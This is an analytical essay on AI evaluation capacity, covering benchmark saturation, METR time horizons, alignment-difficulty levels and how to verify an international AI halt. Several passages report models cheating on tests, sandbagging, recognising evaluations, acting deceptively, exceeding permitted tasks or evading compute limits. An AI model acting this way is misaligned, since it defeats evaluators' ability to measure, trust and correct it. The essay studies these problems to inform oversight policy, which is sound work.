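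The order of events doesn't prove this. Trump has repeatedly rejected AI regulation and has called warnings about the technology a "hoax", so he might well have refused a mandatory scheme even if no company had agreed to testing. Stronger evidence would be a legislature that was ready to pass a law and dropped it because voluntary tests were working. Nothing in the British or American record up to December 2026 clearly fits.

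The White House accord of September 2026 is a more likely substitute for law, because its promises resemble the duties legislators were proposing. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document. They committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies would try to keep their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

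The administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord or settled who in government would act on a bad audit. After Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether the job included reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their methods and the companies get used to being audited. Opponents of legislation can also easily cite it to support their case, but joining a voluntary scheme has not stopped two of its signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, from calling for laws on testing.

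The EU has made it harder for a voluntary practice to become law. Under the original AI Act, the Commission could have given the Code of Practice "general validity", which would have extended its detailed testing rules to companies that had not signed it. Schwab and colleagues report that the EU has since deleted this power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

### What a regulator would inherit

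Security arrangements should carry over well from voluntary testing to binding oversight. Staff with clearances, classified test sites and agreed ways of handling an unreleased model are useful whether a company submits the model voluntarily or because it must, and they take a long time to set up. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations could not replace government reviews because they lack both the clearances and the capacity. The 2026 incidents also provided some painful experience of containment, which a new regulator would otherwise have to acquire.

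Staff who run voluntary tests can also support mandatory oversight if the law lets the regulator use them. The British committee's plan would keep the testers in the institute and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. Researchers who like testing models could then avoid preparing for court, which they may not want to do. But the regulator would depend on the institute's priorities, and would need enough specialists of its own to understand the institute's findings.

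Protocols from voluntary testing can only partly be reused in mandatory oversight, because a company is much more likely to challenge a test that can block a release. The institutes that run voluntary tests have had little reason to prepare for such challenges. They could start by stating before each evaluation which result they would consider unacceptable, and then recording whether the company acted on any such result.

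The effect of mandatory oversight on working relations between testers and companies is the hardest to predict. Anthropic gave Mythos to the British institute while the Commission was still holding meetings about it, and one plausible reason is that the institute could not harm the company legally. Engineers may speak less freely to someone who can delay their product. But a legal duty to provide access, which now depends on goodwill, would settle arguments about it, and a company that shares its model would no longer worry that a competitor had refused. Keeping the testers separate from the regulator might preserve some of the frankness, provided the companies believed the separation was real.

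The institutes never had the powers to compel, publish or stop under voluntary testing, so legislators have to create them. Events of the last year suggest that legislators should write these powers to survive a change of leadership at the institute, a company's suspension of testing and a request from a foreign government.

The powers would still be of little use without enough testers. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could extend its 30-day review by 30 days, but the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI released three new models on 22 September 2026. If the law had covered all three and the NSA had received them together, a single specialist team taking 30 days per review could have finished only two within the 60 days. The third model's developer could then have released it without a completed review.

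## How quickly evaluation methods go out of date

The case for building evaluation capacity early depends partly on how quickly that capacity goes out of date. Most of the evidence on this comes from public tests of mathematics, programming and problem-solving, because evaluators publish dated scores for them. Governments keep many of their tests of AI's weapons and cyberattack capabilities secret, so outsiders can only infer how long those tests remain useful.

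### From launch to saturation

FrontierMath is a benchmark from Epoch AI with problems written by expert mathematicians. The 50 hardest problems form Tier 4, and some could take a specialist several days. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Grok 4 a score of 2% that month, or one problem out of 48, though connection errors affected eight of its attempts.

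Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning models score too high for testers to tell them apart.

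Tier 4 therefore lasted 14 months. Some of the rise came from easier conditions after November 2025, when Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with because more and more of them were running out. But the larger allowance alone could hardly explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, write that benchmarks used to guide research for years but now last only months. They advise launching a test when the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on it, and consider it already obsolete if they score 80% at launch. They also cite advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero.

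A test can go out of date quickly even if models score low on it at first. Tier 4 met the 10% guideline, and ARC-AGI-3 started even lower, with a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026. Six months later, Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 even with the standard harness. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The test can still separate good models from better ones on the standard harness, but it may not do so for long.

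The British institute's cyber range is a simulated network that an attacker must work through in 32 steps. No model completed it until April 2026. One completed run does not saturate a test, because the same model may fail on most attempts, and testers can still compare models by how often they finish and how far they get when they don't.

Saturation also matters less for some rules than for others. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that could complete all 32 steps. Testers could still apply that law long after every leading model had passed, and could use the range to find out when cheaper models caught up. But the range would no longer show whether the leading models were getting more dangerous, so testers would need a harder test to warn a government about the next risk.

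### METR's time horizon

METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, known as the time horizon, has no top mark, so it should last longer than a percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

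p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed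 on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To estimate H, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's progress report for February (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

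The estimates for the best models became very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that just five of the 228 tasks take people that long. On 8 May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

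Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the use of task length as a scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Legislators who wrote a threshold in hours into law would need to know that, as a result, a model needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

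In June, METR calculated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways and got very different results (METR, 2026). It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats a detected cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
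|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that, on the usual method, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. If cheating counted as success, it could do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

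A few attempts can change a model's score a lot when a suite has few tasks. Suppose a suite has five very long tasks, and a model solves two fairly, fails one and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers drop the two tasks it cheated on, the rate is 67%, but it rests on only three results. With fifty such tasks, dropping two would hardly change the estimate.

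METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. Experienced staff could therefore give a useful judgement after their main test failed, but they depended more on OpenAI for evidence.

### The November 2026 suite

METR published a replacement suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that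 take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The suite has a longer range, but its measurements are less certain. Most of the human completion times are estimates, because METR did not have people do the tasks. METR also has only a few tasks that require judgement, too few to predict how quickly models will improve at them. In one, a model must design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

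### Leaked and faulty questions

A test can stop working before models master it. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in February 2026 after an audit. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

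This set was itself a hand-checked version of the original SWE-bench, meant to fix its faults, but the checking evidently removed only some of them. Apollo Research described the set in November 2024, so it lasted at least 15 months before OpenAI dropped it.

FrontierMath had similar trouble. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, one for an error in its wording and the other for an error in its marking. It issued the corrected set in June, and according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors matter most when models score near the top of the scale. If 5% of the questions in a test are impossible, a model that would otherwise score 40% loses about two points. But once models can solve everything else, they all score 95%, and the test can't distinguish between them.

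Testers can check for leaks by withholding some questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. With only 20 problems withheld, Epoch AI would probably notice a large leak but might miss a small one.

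### The cost of longer tasks

Testers can replace saturated or faulty questions, but the replacements cost more as models improve. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. A suite built now to last two years would need tasks that take one person around 4,000 hours, or two years of work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a different study, a single person's attempt would cost $600,000. Two years is also too long to wait for a result, so testers will have to rely on estimates of how long people would take.

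Running the tests also costs more. METR already needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its older suite, which involves about 1,000 runs. In the study with the $150 rate, METR let models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the resulting "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement. An institute that ran 100 such tasks six times each at the full $10,000 would spend $6 million on one evaluation, well over half of the American centre's annual budget.

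The expenditure horizon has an advantage in durability because it has no maximum score. A model's result depends on how much it speeds up the training. The six models METR tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300, which leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may deliberately hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at telling them apart.

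A model that can recognise a test may never sandbag on it, but testers can't tell from a low score whether it has. Cheating and leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable, which is the more dangerous mistake for a regulator.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. The model also cheated, but METR took some reassurance from how openly it did so, because OpenAI would probably also detect something worse. METR would worry more if future models behaved much better, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

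More money for test questions would help with saturation and faults, but much less with models that recognise a test and sandbag, because they may recognise the new questions as a test too. Testers can see from the scores that a test is saturated, but they may not find out for years that a model has been sandbagging, so they could go on trusting a test that no longer works.

### Measures without a fixed set of questions

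Evaluators and companies have started to look for measures that don't need a prepared set of questions. OpenAI, for example, tracks how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers give the agents new work every day, so nobody has to write replacement questions and the answers can't leak in advance.

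The mix of work can change, however. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated more monitoring, the overall success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI also chooses the tasks and estimates the results, so an outside evaluator would need access to its records to check the results.

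OpenAI has also proposed that companies share their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and no model has a perfect score. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that scores from different companies are hard to compare. On OpenAI's own figures, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a regulator who relied on it would have missed most of the progress in between.

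METR tried another approach at Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This kind of investigation can continue for as long as the company allows access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion the way they could check a benchmark result by rerunning the test.

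### How long each part lasts

This table lists the five parts for which the public record gives some idea of durability. Nobody has measured how much of each part would still be useful after three years if nothing were replaced, so the percentages are rough judgements.

| Part | Still useful after three years | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and tasks | 5% | Useful lives from about three months to a little over a year |
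| Elicitation know-how | 50% | Settings change with each model, but the skill of finding them carries over |
| Software | 85% | Inspect has been in use since May 2024 |
| Trained staff | 70% | Some evaluators have outlasted several suites, but companies pay more |
| Access by voluntary agreement | 50% | Britain lost access to new models for some weeks in 2026 |
| Access by legal right | 90% | A government would have to change the law to remove it |

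Test questions go out of date fastest. METR replaced its first suite after ten months, and its second could reliably test the best models for little more than three months. Old questions still have some use for testing weaker models.

Some elicitation know-how goes out of date quickly, and some lasts. METR chooses a harness for each new model by trying it on a small set of tasks, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up GPT-5.6 Sol. Those settings may be useless for the next model. But a tester who has done this for ten models will do it faster for the eleventh, and will know to check whether the model hit its token limit before finishing.

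Evaluation software lasts much longer. Inspect, which predates Tier 4 and has outlived it, is more than two and a half years old and still widely used. Epoch AI upgraded to a newer version of Inspect twice within seven weeks, in December 2025 and January 2026, and recorded each upgrade as a small change of version number. METR changed both its evaluation software and its tasks in January 2026, and found that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in its results.

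There is less evidence about staff. METR was founded in 2023 and had 30 people when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it, and they have produced all three of its suites. Megan Kinniment's work from 2023 is among the early evaluations that Apollo Research cited, and she is listed first on METR's update of November 2026. One long career is little evidence of how many others leave, and neither METR nor the government institutes appear to publish turnover figures. An institute that loses a quarter of its staff each year and hires nobody has 42% of them left after three years, so the 70% in the table depends on the institute paying well enough to keep most people.

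Evaluators' access can last for decades or end in a day. Anthropic plans to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but Mother Jones notes that evaluators like METR still depend on company policy. METR's agreement with OpenAI would have allowed OpenAI to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, even after a test. The European Commission's legal right of access should be much more durable, but it has existed only since August 2026, and no company has yet challenged it in court.

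In the invented example of a government that builds early, about 54% of the capacity had to survive for the project to break even. If the five parts are equally valuable, the estimates in the table give 52% with voluntary access and 60% with a legal right to access. These figures are too rough to distinguish 52% from 54%. The mix of parts matters much more. If test questions account for half the value, only 34% to 39% survives, and building early loses money. A government that mainly buys tests would therefore fall well short of breaking even, while one that mainly builds a team with legal access would probably at least come close.

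Adding the parts together also understates the importance of access, because testers who lose access to a model can't use their software or skills until they regain it.

### Replacing tests as a routine

These estimates assume that institutes never replace their tests, but a good institute does. An exam board writes new papers every year and is no less valuable because pupils have seen last year's. On this view, replacing short-lived tests is an ordinary running cost, and what matters is the institution's ability to keep producing new ones.

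METR, a fairly small non-profit, is good evidence for this reply. It has produced three suites in 20 months, each covering longer tasks than the last, with enough continuity between them for people to follow the trend. Epoch AI also found and corrected the faults in its own benchmark.

New suites have not arrived fast enough to avoid gaps, though. METR published its second suite on 29 January 2026 and warned on 8 May that it was unreliable above 16 hours. The new suite came out on 20 November. METR therefore had a usable suite for the best models for about 14 weeks and then none for 28. If legislators had had a chance to pass a law in August, they would have had METR's judgement but no reliable figure. An institute could reduce this risk by running several suites and replacing them at different times.

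The cost of replacing tests may also grow. Suppose that 3 of the 10 units the government spends on building capacity go on tests, and that it has to replace every test each year. At the same price, replacement would take 3 of the 4 units it spends each year on upkeep, leaving one for salaries, computers and everything else. If each new set of tests cost 50% more than the one before, the first replacement would cost 4.5 units, more than the whole upkeep budget.

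AI might keep down the cost of replacing tests by writing the new ones. METR's finding that none of the models' designs was useful suggests that models cannot yet do the hardest part, deciding what to measure and how. They can probably already help with the rest, such as coding a task that a person has designed. If models become good enough to design whole evaluations, replacing old ones would be much cheaper, but testers would have to make sure that a model had not written a test that it or its successors could easily pass.

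Until then, the reply holds for institutions whose budgets cover new tests every year and can rise as the tasks get longer. It fails for a single large grant to build a set of tests, because the tests may be out of date before the next budget. Detailed laws have a similar problem. El Filali and Bedar observe that regulators usually require evaluation without specifying the method, because a detailed rule would soon be obsolete. A law could avoid being either vague or quickly outdated by naming the body that chooses the tests and requiring it to publish a new choice at least once a year.

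## Whether the same capacity is useful at every level of alignment difficulty

Supporters of early spending say that evaluation capacity would be useful whether alignment proved easy or hard. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes an early version of this claim. Anthropic wanted better ways to tell how safe a model is, and expected them to help in three cases. If alignment were easy (the "optimistic" case), they would demonstrate that models were safe. In the intermediate case, they would help keep the risk low. If alignment were hard (the "pessimistic" case), they would help convince other people that nobody could make very advanced AI safe.

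Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, divided the range more finely in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level is defined by what it would take to align AI powerful enough to transform society, from training on people's ratings of a model's answers at level 2 to no method working at level 10. Martin assumes that above level 3, a model that behaves perfectly in front of people has probably learned to please them rather than to share their goals, so testers can no longer rely on behaviour alone. His follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), treats levels 1 to 3 as easy, 4 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as hard. Martin ordered the levels by his own judgement.

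Experts still disagree about how hard alignment is, and some have changed their minds. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which disputes such optimism. A government therefore has to ask how useful its testers would be at each level of difficulty.

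### If alignment is easy

Misuse is a larger share of the danger when alignment is easy. Martin points out that the harm people can do with a powerful, obedient model doesn't depend on how hard it was to make the model obedient. In that case, evaluators would spend most of their time testing whether models help people build weapons or break into computers, and whether the safeguards hold.

Ordinary product rules could handle much of the rest. Martin's example is an automated research system that tried to get round limits on its computing use and download unauthorised software. Its designers had rewarded it for completing research without telling it to respect those limits. The system didn't hide what it was doing, and the designers noticed. Martin thinks testing, incident reports and regulation of the kind used in cybersecurity would be enough to deal with such faults, as long as AI did not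 advance too quickly for these measures.

Verification would also be fairly cheap, because a model that scored high for truthfulness and usually refused dangerous requests in tests would be roughly as truthful and safe as it appeared. A regulator could let a company sell a model because it had passed these tests. An elaborate search for hidden aims would waste money, because it would find nothing.

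### If alignment is intermediate

Tests of tendencies matter most in the intermediate case, where some models are safe to release and others are not. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. It had also become better at finishing difficult work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so a test of ability alone would have made it look like an improvement. The same article also reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to make an agent persistent without making it overstep.

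Nobody outside OpenAI could have required it to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulations, the Institute found that model more likely than two older ones to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software. No law specified how much of that behaviour was acceptable.

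GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were visible, but Martin describes two imaginary models whose faults would be harder to find. "Helper" tells the truth whenever someone can check its answer, but when a user asks about an economic policy that no expert can analyse, it gives the answer the user wants. Testers could catch Helper by asking questions that seem impossible to check but whose answers they already know. "Planner" writes excellent factory schedules while it quietly studies the factory's network security, and it won't act until it is sure of success. Testers could tempt Planner for months and see nothing wrong, so they would need to examine its internal workings.

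Evaluators have so far met only easier versions of this problem. Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a goal above all else, and in one scenario the model wrote down a plan to choose the option that would get it deployed so that it could pursue the goal afterwards, then chose that option. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that the misaligned behaviour found up to then was easy to detect because models put their motives in their written reasoning and testers could create scenarios that elicited the behaviour. He expects more capable models to hide it better.

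Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. An institute could use them to check its own methods. If its staff examined twenty models, some of them model organisms, without knowing which were misaligned, and missed half of the misaligned ones, a minister would know that passing the institute's tests is only weak evidence that a model is aligned. But the check covers only the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to create.

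### If alignment is hard

At Martin's highest levels, a model's abilities increase suddenly, and methods that worked on weaker models fail on stronger ones. He imagines a company whose techniques have prevented deception in every system up to human level. It applies them to a more advanced system, which adopts a hidden goal anyway and pursues it once outside the test environment. The company's earlier good results were accurate, but they did not predict how the next model would behave.

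Anthropic described the same difficulty in 2023, writing that if a model appeared aligned even on very hard tests, the world might be in either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic.

Suppose experts think there is a 60% chance that a model is aligned, a 30% chance that it is misaligned and bad at hiding it, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and hides it perfectly. Testers tempt the model to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved. Suppose also that aligned models and perfect deceivers always pass this test, while clumsy deceivers pass one time in five. If the model passes, the chance that it is aligned rises from 60% to 79%, but the chance that it is a perfect deceiver also rises from 10% to 13%. However many tests of this kind the model passes, the chance that it is aligned can't go above about 86%.

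Other kinds of tests might get past that limit. Anthropic thought that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would make it "merely very difficult" to tell the best case from the worst. Hubinger adds that a more capable model can act better in a test but may be no better at avoiding thoughts about the test. Martin is less hopeful and warns that when alignment is very difficult, even interpretability combined with long, realistic simulations could give false security. Nobody has a dangerous model skilled at deception on which to test these claims.

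Capability tests are more useful in the hard case because a success shows that the model has the ability, whatever its aims are. A government could agree beforehand to stop development if a model breaks into a well-defended test network. The model might deliberately fail, however. Further training can reveal a hidden ability when people can supply examples, as they can for known software faults, but Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply examples of an attack that no person has thought of. A government that relies on capability tests may therefore stop development too late.

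Evaluators could also publish their results as evidence of danger. Anthropic said that in the hard case its role would be to warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. But a high score on a hacking test shows only that a model is powerful, and an obedient model might get the same score. To show that alignment is hard, researchers would also have to show that the best available alignment methods fail.

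The difference matters because governments may respond to a powerful model by racing to build a better one. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), which Martin wrote with two colleagues, compares international cooperation, a race led by the United States and its allies, and a global moratorium. They favour the race more when alignment is easy and time is short, and the moratorium when alignment is very hard, unless powerful AI is decades away. A government that knew only how powerful a model was could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which strategy to pursue.

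### The five parts of capacity in each case

| Part | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Useful: misuse tests and ordinary benchmarks | Useful: tests of tendencies and safeguards | Capability tests useful as triggers; good behaviour could mislead |
| People | Useful | Useful, especially for finding deception | Useful for recognising danger; could mislead if asked to certify safety |
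| Tools | Useful | Useful, with additions for studying a model's internal workings | Useful for capability tests; could mislead if the model recognises them |
| Secure facilities | Useful for weapons tests; extra containment little used | Useful for secrets and containment | Useful early on; no use against a model that nobody can contain |
| Access | Black-box access often enough | White-box access needed | Useful during training; may come too late at release |

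Evaluation capacity built for a world where alignment is hard would mostly also work in one where it is easy. A team that can examine a model's internal workings during training can also check whether the finished model helps people make weapons. A team that gets only a week with a finished model could do much of the work needed if alignment is easy, but little that would help if it is hard. The claim that capacity is useful at every level of difficulty is therefore much more plausible for experienced staff with deep, early access than for a large collection of benchmarks.

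Deep access would be expensive. Martin expects the cost of verifying alignment to rise exponentially with difficulty, though he offers no measurements. In reply to a reader, he accepts that AI could slow this increase by doing some of the research.

### When a passed test does harm

Mistakes do the most damage if alignment is hard. In that case, a passed test could give a government what *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) calls "a false sense of security" and lead it to allow a system that nobody should have built.

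The harm in the hard case could outweigh the benefits in the other two. Suppose a government puts the chances of the easy, intermediate and hard cases at 40%, 40% and 20%, and thinks its testers would be worth 20 units in the easy case and 100 in the intermediate one. That gives an expected benefit of 48 units. If misleading results would do more than 240 units of harm in the hard case, the testers would do more harm than good in expectation. That threshold is only 2.4 times the benefit in the intermediate case, and the harm might include human extinction.

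Only harm that the testing causes should count, though. If the company would have released the model anyway, a false pass changes little. Because the British and American institutes only advise, a false pass does harm mainly by reassuring companies and legislators who might otherwise be more careful. The danger would grow if governments gained the power to refuse a release. It would be greatest during a halt in AI development, when a false pass might lead governments to end the halt.

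### Tests that forbid and tests that permit

Governments could avoid much of this harm by using tests to forbid models but never to permit them. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, can show that the model is misaligned but never that it is aligned. Similarly, completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability.

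*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes a milder proposal, which is to treat every result as a lower bound and keep a conservative safety margin. This makes sense for misuse, where evaluators can estimate how much more an attacker might get out of a model. It helps less with a model that hides its aims, because nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

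A rule that uses tests only to forbid models needs another way to decide which models to allow. If a law let companies release any model that had not failed a test, a pass would have the same effect as a permit. To avoid this, the law would have to ban the most capable models by default and require more than a passed test to lift the ban. MIRI's proposed cap on training computation comes close to this, since training runs above the cap would be illegal however well earlier models behaved. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a missed review deadline would have the same effect as a permit.

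The rule should also specify in advance which test results would require a developer to stop. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to commit to "conservative red lines", well short of the danger point, and to halt when a test result crosses one until they have a principled case for safety. They expect strong economic and political pressure at that moment to accept a quick fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify stopping.

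Repeated testing makes quick fixes especially dangerous. Suppose a misaligned model fails a test half the time, and after each failure the developer makes a superficial fix that leaves the model's aims unchanged. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). A developer should therefore have to explain what caused the failure and face new tests before trying again. OpenAI said it would investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse, but it alone decides when the explanation is good enough.

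*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an institution can override an accurate finding in favour of other priorities, so someone must also have a duty to act on a bad result. That duty must begin before release, because a misaligned model could do great harm during training or internal use.

The drawback of such a rule is greatest if alignment is easy, because it would keep safe and useful models off the market however well they scored on tests. Governments could reduce this drawback by letting passed tests count in favour of weaker models, which could do only limited damage even if they had hidden aims, and applying the stricter rule above a set level of ability. They could then lower that level as soon as tests gave bad results, but would need other evidence to raise it, such as a much better understanding of why models behave as they do.

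## What evaluations could verify under an international halt

Governments that agreed to a halt would have to check four things: where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for banned training, whether banned research has stopped, and what existing models can do. Only the last requires testing models. Inspectors could check the others by counting hardware, reading records and questioning people.

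### Finding the chips

The simplest way to locate chips is to send inspectors to data centres, where they would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could start doing this immediately, as long as they let foreign inspectors in.

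Verifiers could also find a chip's rough location without visiting it. Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Servers around the world would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from a different place. MIRI points out that manufacturers did not design current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

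Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips rather than data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. A data centre is easier to hide, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor data centres with 5,000 chips or even fewer.

### Ruling out banned training

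Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask each operator to account for how the chips have been used. The operator keeps a record of all the work, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained computing time is too little for a banned training run.

A low training limit makes it demanding to rule out banned training runs. By the MIRI draft's figures, sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to reach the draft's upper limit, or roughly 1,600 chip-weeks. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 520,000 chip-weeks a year. Its operator would have to account for about 99.7% of that time to rule out even one banned run.

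Inspectors could check the record by repeating the work behind a random sample of entries in a data centre that both sides trust. Suppose the record has 100,000 entries, and the operator has falsified 300 of them to hide a banned run. If inspectors check 1% of the entries, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. This assumes that repeating the work always exposes a false entry, but small differences between chips can make even correctly recorded work give slightly different results when repeated.

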